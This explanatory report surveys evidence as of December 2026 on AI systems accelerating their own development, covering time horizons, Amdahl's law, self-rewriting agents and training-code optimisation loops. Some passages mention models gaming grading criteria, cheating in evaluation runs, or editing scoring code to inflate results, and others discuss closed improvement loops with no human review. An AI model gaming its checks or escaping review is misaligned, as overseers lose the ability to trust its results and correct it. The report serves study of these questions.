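# Can AI systems improve their own training and development, and how fast? The evidence as of December 2026

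## What an AI development cycle is, and what "from years to hours" would mean

An AI development cycle is all the work between deciding what to try for a new AI model and releasing it: research, data, training, testing and review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that humans drove every step for most of AI's history, and that the company, which makes the Claude models, now delegates a growing share of the work to AI. This delegation is usually called AI research automation. The work goes to agents, which are language models that run code and use tools over many steps to finish a task. According to the *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set research priorities and judge which results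 to pursue.

Nobody has documented a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time, being developed in hours rather than years. Some people conclude that AI development has become this fast, but most of the figures behind that claim measure something other than calendar time.

### The stages of the cycle

A stage runs at human pace when its length depends on how long people need to think, read, argue and decide, and at machine pace when it depends on chips and software. Most stages contain some of both.

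The cycle begins with choosing ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a new source of data, or a different way of rewarding good answers. Humans do most of this work. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told *Der Spiegel* that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*).

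The team then runs small experiments, training a small model or training a larger one briefly, to see whether an idea helps before spending serious money on it. Agents have sped up the coding for these experiments a good deal, but the hardware still limits how fast the training runs finish. The runs also have to share experiment compute, the computing power a company sets aside for testing ideas.

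Data preparation means collecting text, code and images, removing duplicates and junk, and building tasks for the model to practise on. Software does the filtering, while people negotiate licences and decide what goes into the training data.

The model then goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous dataset by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights. Pretraining occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months and is the clearest case of machine pace. An engineer who writes code ten times faster does not shorten a run already under way, though more chips or more efficient training code would shorten the next one.

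Later training turns the text predictor into a usable assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring method grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This loop runs as fast as the computers allow when a program can grade the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding. But if good work is hard to recognise, people have to write the grading criteria and look for ways the model has gamed them.

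Testing an AI system often requires human work as well as computing time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how long one of METR's own evaluations takes. Its roughly 1,000 runs, six for each task, should in theory take about a day. In practice, the process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people check suspicious runs for cheating.

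Safety review and release come last. People read the test results and decide which safeguards the model needs and whether to release it. Agents can prepare the documents, but the remaining time goes to scrutiny, so a company that cuts that time scrutinizes the model less.

These stages overlap. A company may be testing one model while it pretrains the next and tries out ideas for the one after that. Anyone timing a cycle from outside has to account for this overlap.

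### Three measures of speed

The simplest thing to measure is the time one task takes. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data. The Fable 5 group took roughly 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and it compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with working without it. It also counted only active human work, and its result can't be used to predict when any developer's next model will arrive.

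"From years to hours" seems to describe the calendar time it takes to produce a new model, from the first decision to the release. Outsiders rarely know when that first decision was made, so they tend to count the time between releases instead, which can be short. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But work on successive models overlaps, so this gap does not show that Anthropic built Opus 4.6 in that time.

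The rate of capability progress is how much scores on a common scale rise per year. METR estimated this rate for Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR put it at about twice Anthropic's historical rate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

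The rate of AI progress and the length of the development cycle can change independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a company releases a model every six months and each one gains 5 points on some scale, for a total of 10 points a year. If better research raises the gain to 10 points per model, the rate of progress doubles, but the company still releases a model every six months. If the company instead releases a model every three months with gains of 2.5 points each, the cycle is half as long, but progress remains at 10 points a year.

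### Time horizon

The best-known figures on AI speed are in hours, which is probably one reason people confuse them with development times. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. One way to write such a curve is

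P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, k sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

In METR's first dataset, from March 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or a little more than tripled each year (METR 2026). Growth then sped up. In early 2026 the estimate was about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the test had few tasks left that were too hard for the model. By May METR had added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

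METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026 and uses much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That rate compounds to about tenfold a year.

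The models did worse on the tasks in the update that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of the testing stage of a development cycle, so the models' failure at it is more relevant to the cycle than another coding success would be.

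The trend is more robust than the individual time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of twelve hours, that gives a range of about five to 28 hours. The data are weakest for long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set it released in January 2026.

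The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Current horizons are far above that range, so the finding weakens the evidence from the early part of the trend more than from the recent part.

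A stronger criticism is that tidy test tasks make models look more capable than they are on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on Naam's conversion from a general capability index to METR's scale rather than a direct measurement. But METR also reports that performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole instead of relying only on automatic tests.

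Even if all these problems went away, a model with a solid 16-hour horizon would not make a development cycle take 16 hours. The 16 hours are how long a skilled person with little knowledge of the project would need. The agent is usually several times faster on tasks it completes, and METR says that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work by itself.

A 50% time horizon also means that a model often fails at tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. At that success rate, a project that needs every part to work also needs a person or system to catch the failures.

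A development cycle also involves a very large number of tasks of all lengths, many of which cannot start until a training run ends. METR's horizon doesn't add tasks together in this way, since it counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A longer horizon also means a more capable model, but if the horizon were read as a cycle length, its rise from five hours to twelve would mean that AI development had slowed by more than half.

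### Amdahl's law

What faster tasks do to the whole cycle depends on everything that has not become faster. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967, and it holds for any process made of parts. When only part of a process speeds up, the part left unchanged limits the total gain:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, s is how many times faster that part has become, and S is how many times faster the whole has become.

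In an example with invented numbers, a development cycle lasts 12 months, of which 8 run at human pace and 4 at machine pace. AI speeds up all the human-pace work but none of the machine-pace work.

| Speed-up of the human-pace part | Human-pace months | Machine-pace months | Whole cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 12 months | 1 |
| 2 times | 4 | 4 | 8 months | 1.5 |
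| 10 times | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 months | 2.5 |
| Infinite | 0 | 4 | 4 months | 3 |

A tenfold speed-up of two-thirds of the work shortens the cycle by a factor of 2.5. Even if researchers worked infinitely fast, the cycle would still take four months of machine time. The table's figures also assume that AI can speed up all the human-pace work, which is optimistic. If one of the eight months is a safety review that people insist on doing themselves, a tenfold speed-up of the other seven gives a cycle of 0.7 + 1 + 4 = 5.7 months.

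The formula treats the shares as fixed, but companies can change them. Agents can write more efficient training code, which shortens the machine-pace part, and managers can run stages at the same time. But researchers who produce ten times as many ideas also want ten times as many experiments, which lengthens the queue for chips. To finish the 12-month cycle in a day, a company would still have to make both parts about 365 times faster.

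### Recursive self-improvement and closed loops

The more dramatic versions of the claim assume that speed-ups will lead to further speed-ups. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, which could do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

The modern term is recursive self-improvement: an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the improved system carries out the next round. The second condition is harder to meet. An agent that fixes code it wrote and reruns a test has improved that piece of work, but the agent itself is unchanged for the next job. An agent that gives itself a new tool has changed how it will handle later jobs, but the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* counts this as recursion only if the change also makes the agent better at producing further improvements.

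The AI Security Institute and Anthropic both reserve the term for AI that develops its successor without human intervention. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet".

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) is the most thorough survey so far of the long range between the first coding assistant and that extreme. It covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them partly by what the system improves. In 393 papers the system improves its behaviour in use, in 340 its weights through training, in 318 the method that judges its results, and in 139 AI research itself. The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

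They also ask who checks each improvement before it counts, which they call the degree of loop closure:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person reviews every change, as with a coding assistant.
- Human-on-the-loop: an automatic signal such as a test suite or proof checker decides which changes look good, while people audit the outcomes and control release.
- Closed loop: the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review.

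Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside measure, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, where it also changes the measure or the mechanism by which it improves. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind with a human on the loop, and every category has few examples of closed loops. They acknowledge that companies publish only part of what they do and that the most advanced loops are probably inside companies, so the survey may miss them. The survey also covers only a sample of papers, which one person classified, and its counts include some that are off-topic.

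*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) covers 114 studies in which researchers built and tested an improvement loop. In 90 of them, the researchers call their own loop or system recursive self-improvement. The search selected papers with that phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract, so the share doesn't apply to AI research in general. Still, a paper with the phrase in its title may well describe just a bounded loop with a fixed test at the end.

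How much of a development loop runs without people is separate from how long each round takes. A fully closed loop could take months per round if each one included a large pretraining run, and a loop that completes a round every five minutes can still have a person reading the results each morning.

### Where "years to hours" comes from

Statements close to this wording exist, but they are about smaller or different things. The nearest match for "hours" is in *The Self-Improving Wave*, a blog post that describes the cycle collapsing "from weeks to hours". That cycle is a round of retraining on local hardware, in which a model on one machine generates training data, evaluates itself and updates its weights.

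The "years" have other sources. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes more than 800 software fixes at Anthropic in April 2026 that the company's engineers thought would have taken people four years without AI. Those fixes reduced errors in a service that customers use but did not produce a new model. Forecasts are another source. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months. In scenarios of an intelligence explosion, the time is sometimes weeks or days. These forecasts concern the rate of capability progress and assume a degree of automation that no company has announced.

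The Semafor news report *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) made a vaguer claim, that design cycles were getting shorter with humans still in the loop. That is plausible, but far short of cycles that take hours. Going from two years to ten hours would be a speed-up of about 1,750 times, whereas METR's figures are 1.8 times for one research task and about 2 times for the rate of progress at one company.

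As of early December 2026, no company or outside researcher has published a case of a frontier model going from first idea to release in hours or days. Schlak surveyed the field in July and found that no AI could create a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI could already optimise small parts of its own software, such as code that controls how quickly a model trains. OpenAI has used GPT-5.6 Sol to speed up low-level production code and to improve a small helper model, but Turing Post similarly concludes that neither job amounts to a system developing successive generations of AI by itself. The loops that finish in hours train a model small enough to retrain many times a day, and they produce a number that a program can check.

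## Speeding up training code: loops that do finish in hours

An agent that speeds up training code works in a short loop. It reads the code, changes something, trains a small model with the new version and scores the result using a measure that people chose in advance. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the earlier version and tries something else. The score is usually either the time training takes to reach a set quality or the quality the model reaches in a set time.

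### One file, one score, five minutes

One of the simplest versions is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, presented in March 2026. According to techntrek (2026), the AI agent may edit only one file of training code. It can't change the file that prepares the data, install new software or alter the code that calculates the score. Each experiment runs for the same few minutes, so the loop completes about 12 an hour, or around 100 overnight. Karpathy writes the agent's instructions in a text file, including what to leave alone and when to stop.

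The score is called validation bits per byte, and it measures how well the trained model predicts text that it did not train on:

bits per byte = L / (B × ln 2)

Here L is the model's total prediction loss on that text, in natural logarithms, and B is the length of the text in bytes. Lower values are better. Researchers more often report the loss per token, the chunk of text a model reads at one time. But an agent that can redesign the model may also change the size of the chunks, which would change the loss per token even if the predictions were no better. Dividing by bytes avoids that problem.

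In one run on a model eight layers deep, the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 of the changes, according to the website vibecodehq. The changes it kept included a different batch size (how much text the model processes before each weight update), training schedule, and number of layers. A human engineer tuning a small model would try the same things.

The best-known run used a 12-layer model and lasted two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time. About 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, which is acceptable when a failed experiment takes only a few minutes of computing.

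Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. When 700 changes are tested against the same score, some will look better by luck, but lucky changes are unlikely to help a different model as well. So the gain was real. But the larger model was still small, so it is unclear how much of the 11% would remain at the size of a frontier model.

Karpathy thinks the approach will work at frontier companies too. Kahn quotes him as saying that it is "a lot more complex at scale", because a frontier company's training code is vastly longer than his 630 lines, but that the rest is "just engineering". He expects companies to have many agents tune small models and then to promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. Tuning the small models would stay as fast as autoresearch, but each promotion would need a longer and more expensive training run.

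Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that also search automatically for better model designs and settings. They are right that the loop is old, but AutoML systems mostly generate proposals through random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while Karpathy's agent can read research papers, write any code and take earlier results into account. This should mean fewer wasted experiments, though it doesn't make any single experiment shorter.

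### From 3 times faster to 70 times

The largest speed-ups come from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Each model receives the training code for a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

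Anthropic later found a flaw in its measurements. Training time depends on the computer's processor, and earlier runs had used whichever of several types was free. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated the test on one fixed type of processor. It published the new scores, each averaged over roughly 30 attempts, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and risks.

| Model | Speed-up first published | Speed-up in the June 2026 re-run |
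|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99 times | 3.95 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 times | 6.55 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53 times | 16.45 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09 times | 30.75 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42 times | 60.81 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77 times | 50.67 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61 times |

The speed-up of 52 for Mythos Preview matches neither of the two figures in the system card. Mythos Preview's speed-up is 14 to 17 times Opus 4's by any of the three figures, so the trend holds whichever is right. Mythos 5's gain over Mythos Preview was much smaller, at about 14%.

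Opus 4.8 did worse than the model before it because it tended to stop early. Anthropic read the records of its attempts and found that it typically judged the result good enough after one round of follow-up improvements. Its best attempts came close to the best of Opus 4.7. A model's score on this test therefore depends on how long it keeps working as well as on how good its ideas are.

Mythos 5's 69.61 is the highest score Anthropic has published for the test. The company didn't run the test on Mythos 5.1 in September because, according to its *System Card* (2026), recent models had already passed the highest human baselines on many of its automated research tests.

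None of these multiples would apply to a real training run. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". Engineers at a frontier company have already spent years removing waste from their own training code, so an agent has less left to remove.

Another test in the same Anthropic system card shows how much a speed-up depends on the starting code. In it, the model speeds up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Anthropic estimates that a person would get a speed-up of 4 times after one hour, 200 times after eight hours and 300 times after forty. On the training code, four to eight hours of human work give a speed-up of only 4 times. A model's speed-up therefore means little without a human result on the same code for comparison.

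Large multiples also exaggerate the time saved. If the starting code took 100 minutes, a fourfold speed-up would cut that to 25 minutes and a 52-fold speed-up to just under 2. Going from 52-fold to 70-fold would save another half a minute.

In less than a year, though, the models went from slightly below what a person achieves in half a day to far above it. Anthropic calls this superhuman, which seems right for optimising a small, clearly specified piece of training code.

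### Agents and a human record

Every attempt in Anthropic's test starts from the same slow code. The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because agents have to improve on code that people have already spent a long time optimising. It is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The main track starts from a model with 124 million weights, and training ends when the loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28.

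METR (2026) reviewed the contest's history and found that 36 contributors set 77 records in the 22 months from May 2024 to March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

Most of that work came in small steps. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind that drop, each saving roughly half a second to four seconds. METR sorted the records by originality and found that the less original ones, such as switching to a newly released software library, together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speed-up of 31 times. Because speed-ups multiply, the more original ones contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

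One of those deeper ideas was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training, which the third record introduced. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. So an idea tested on a tiny model did carry over to frontier scale, though it is one idea out of 77 records.

By March 2026, four of the records credited an AI agent, each alongside a human:

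- Hiverge improved how the chips share the training work, and adjusted some of the connections between the model's layers.
- Locus combined several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel.
- Aster changed how kernels read and write memory.
- Station changed the learning rate and had the model start training on shorter texts. It also discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its own settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

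METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate contributions. These ratings are weak evidence that agents have worse ideas than people, because a random sample of four recent human records would look much the same. The four records are also weak evidence that agents can do this research alone, because METR doesn't know how closely people directed the agents, how much computing power the agents used or how many attempts failed first. Some of the ideas may also have been in the agents' training data.

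In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect let two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, work for two weeks on a separate track of the contest. Contestants on this track try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimiser (the method that updates the weights), the schedules, the starting weights and some other settings. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human result.

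This is a 2% improvement. Beating a record that skilled people had worked on is impressive, but the agents needed two weeks and the equivalent of about 40 chips running day and night. The research took that long, even though each run used only 1.4 chip-hours on average, because each successful change brought only a small improvement.

In June, Wang (2026) reported that a system from the AI developer Recursive_SI had cut the main-track time by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

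Newer models may be doing better than these results suggest. Before Mythos 5.1 was released in September, METR tested it on a restricted version of the speedrun and found it markedly better than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5 and Opus 5. In findings published in Anthropic's system card, METR described this as consistent with above-trend progress in some skills that AI research needs. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for tasks like this one. If so, the result is a less reliable guide to how the model would do on research it hadn't been trained for.

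### From one computation to a whole training run

Google DeepMind has used this kind of loop on a frontier model's own training. Its agent AlphaEvolve keeps a large collection of programs and develops many of them at once, where Karpathy's agent follows a single path. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the steps:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that the agent may change and writes a function that scores any version of it.
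2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its collection, together with some others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt.
3. Google's Gemini models propose specific edits. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The scoring function runs the edited program. The engineer can set easy tests first, so that bad versions fail before they use much computing time.
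5. AlphaEvolve adds the program and its score to the collection, and the loop starts again.

One task was to speed up a kernel that multiplies matrices, an operation that Gemini's training repeats constantly. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the chip. Google's experts had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on Google's own AI chips. It could change only how the kernel divided the work, not the arithmetic, so a faster version could not give wrong answers. The team used half of the matrix shapes for the search and the other half to check that the rule worked on new shapes.

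The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, and this reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The gain shrinks because the kernel is only a small part of training, as Amdahl's law describes. A kernel that runs 23% faster finishes the same work in 1 / 1.23, or 81%, of the time, which saves 19%. If that takes 1% off the whole run, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of it (0.01 / 0.19). This is a rough estimate because the published figures are rounded averages. In a 100-day run, AlphaEvolve's rule would save one day, and even a kernel that took no time would save only about five.

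Such gains could add up, but halving the training time in steps of 1% would take 69 of them, each from a part of the code that was still inefficient. At Google's scale even one is worth having, because 1% of a frontier training run is a lot of computing. Another AlphaEvolve program, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

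The saving in engineers' time was far larger. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning the kernel used to take several months of engineering and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind (2025), announcing the system, said it used to take weeks. Either way, AI did a slow piece of development work in a small fraction of the time. The result is easy to misquote because the drop from months to days was in the time needed to tune one kernel, while Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

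Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding what a computer should keep in its fast memory, where a concerted human effort had previously taken months. Google now uses it regularly in designing its next AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, a much bigger gain than Gemini's 1%, probably because Klarna's training code had more room for improvement than code that Google's specialists had already tuned. The update has no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud still advertises AlphaEvolve with the original 23% and 1%.

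### Why these loops are fast

These loops finish in hours mainly because the models are small. Karpathy's agent could run 700 experiments in two days because each took minutes. If each had required a month of pretraining, running them one after another would have taken 58 years. A company could run some at the same time, but each would need its own cluster of chips.

The fastest loops use small models, so they are likely to miss some of the most valuable improvements. METR cites 2025 research by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the biggest gains in training efficiency came from innovations whose benefits grow with model size. A loop that tests everything on a small model may discard such an innovation because it doesn't help at that size, and may keep a change that stops working on larger models.

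These loops also need a score that takes little compute to calculate and is hard to cheat. Karpathy put the scoring code off limits because an agent that could edit it could improve its score without improving the model. Anthropic counts a speed-up only if the code still passes every correctness test. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for running one of Google's models, Novikov and colleagues had a program compare the new code's output with the original's on random inputs. The search could run without people, but human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

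Much of AI research has no such score. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. In findings that Anthropic published, METR judged Mythos 5.1 especially strong where success is measured by a clear number and feedback is plentiful, but below expert level at open-ended research. METR tentatively thinks that in a significant part of AI research, feedback is scarcer and takes more resources to get.

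In all these cases, people also decided what the agent should improve. Karpathy chose the score, the speedrun's organisers chose the target loss, and Google's engineers chose the kernel. The agent therefore didn't have to work out which problem was worth solving, which is slow and uncertain. A person has to set up each new loop, but that is a small effort if the loop then runs hundreds of experiments.

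The loops mostly improve something other than the agent itself, though agents that rewrite their own harness are an exception. Kahn points out that Karpathy's agent was adjusting a different and much less sophisticated model. AlphaEvolve comes closer to self-improvement, because it runs on Gemini and made Gemini's training more efficient. But it benefits only when Google trains a new Gemini and builds the next AlphaEvolve on it, and Novikov and colleagues say that loop takes "on the order of months".

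## Agents and models that change themselves

AlphaEvolve doesn't benefit from its own work until there is a new Gemini model. An agent can improve itself much sooner by rewriting its harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory, because the new version can run as soon as the program restarts. In a self-improving system, each accepted change is carried into the next round.

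A harness change affects how a model works, such as which files it sees or how often it retries. Changing the model's weights normally takes more training, though two papers from November 2026 describe ways to avoid that.

Carrying a change forward doesn't by itself make improvement recursive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agent that solves the most tasks may not be the one that builds the best successors. If improvement compounds, later rounds should produce larger gains, or take less time or money, than they would have if the original agent were still making the changes.

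### Agents that rewrite their harness

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

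1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, then more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

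Over 80 rounds, the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. The gains came from new agent features, such as editing a few lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and making several attempts and using a model to choose the best one. These features also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent.

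AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the idea to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a task, such as training a model to reach a target, and a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the new version if it scores higher on data the research agent cannot see.

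The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs of the loop accepted only two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which the loop had never worked on.

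The original research agent put its entire history into every prompt and always built on its best solution so far. The final version switched between several strategies and replaced the history with short summaries, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller. Shorter prompts leave more of a fixed budget for further attempts.

AIDE² was less recursive than this suggests. For all eight days, the engineers' agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote an agent running on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The improved agent took over the rewriting only in a separate test.

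Both systems have to run every candidate on a set of tasks. ELITE, which Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, skips that step. In each round, the agent proposes seven changes to itself and builds each one separately. It then reads the code of all the working versions and combines the compatible parts into one new agent. Automatic checks test only whether the new agent runs and can use its tools. The researchers score it on real tasks after the run is over.

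On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%, averaged over three runs. Its ten rounds took 4.9 hours and cost about $8.

| System, starting from the same agent | Score on the 60 tasks | Score on SWE-bench Verified | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | none | none |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 43 hours | $45 |
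| Huxley–Gödel Machine, a later variant | 88.3% | 65.3% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

None of the systems used SWE-bench Verified while improving, so ELITE's lead on it suggests that the other two had partly adapted to the 60 tasks they were scored on. ELITE was faster because each attempt took little time. Judging by its hourly rate, it attempted about 80 changes, compared with about 25 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

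In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed, most of ELITE's gain came from the first accepted update, which took the score to 81.7%. Four more updates added five points, or three more solved tasks, and two of the updates along the way made the agent worse. But with a better starting agent and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the gains came later. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. The early jump may therefore reflect how basic the first starting agent was more than a general pattern in self-improvement.

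### Models that edit their own weights

Training adjusts a model's weights by calculating how each one should change to reduce errors. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Rewriting, a method that does not use this calculation. The model reads its graded answers to maths problems, inspects its own weights and internal activity, and writes a short program that changes some of the weights. It can then test the edited version against the original on the same problems.

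Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8% this way. This reported gain of 6.6 points came from the best of eight sessions, each lasting up to three hours. Every session started from the original weights, and they differed only in their random seed. The model submitted no edit in five of the sessions, and its edits in the other three raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points.

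The three accepted versions happened to come in ascending order, so a chart of the latest accepted version rises steadily. No edit built on an earlier one, so the eight sessions were all attempts at a first round. Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe the rise as a model that keeps getting better.

The gain in accuracy also probably came more from the model finishing its answers than from it getting better at mathematics. The original model often failed to finish an answer within the length limit, sometimes because it repeated one sentence hundreds of times. The best edit cut the share of unfinished answers from 33.6% to 26.1%, a drop about as large as the gain in accuracy. This repair is useful, but it leaves fewer unfinished answers for another round to fix.

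Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion model eventually withdrew its edits, while the 9-billion model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion model did better because it measured how its internal activity differed between finished and unfinished answers, and used its tests to decide what to keep. The experiment covered only one model family and few sessions, so it doesn't show exactly how large a model must be to succeed.

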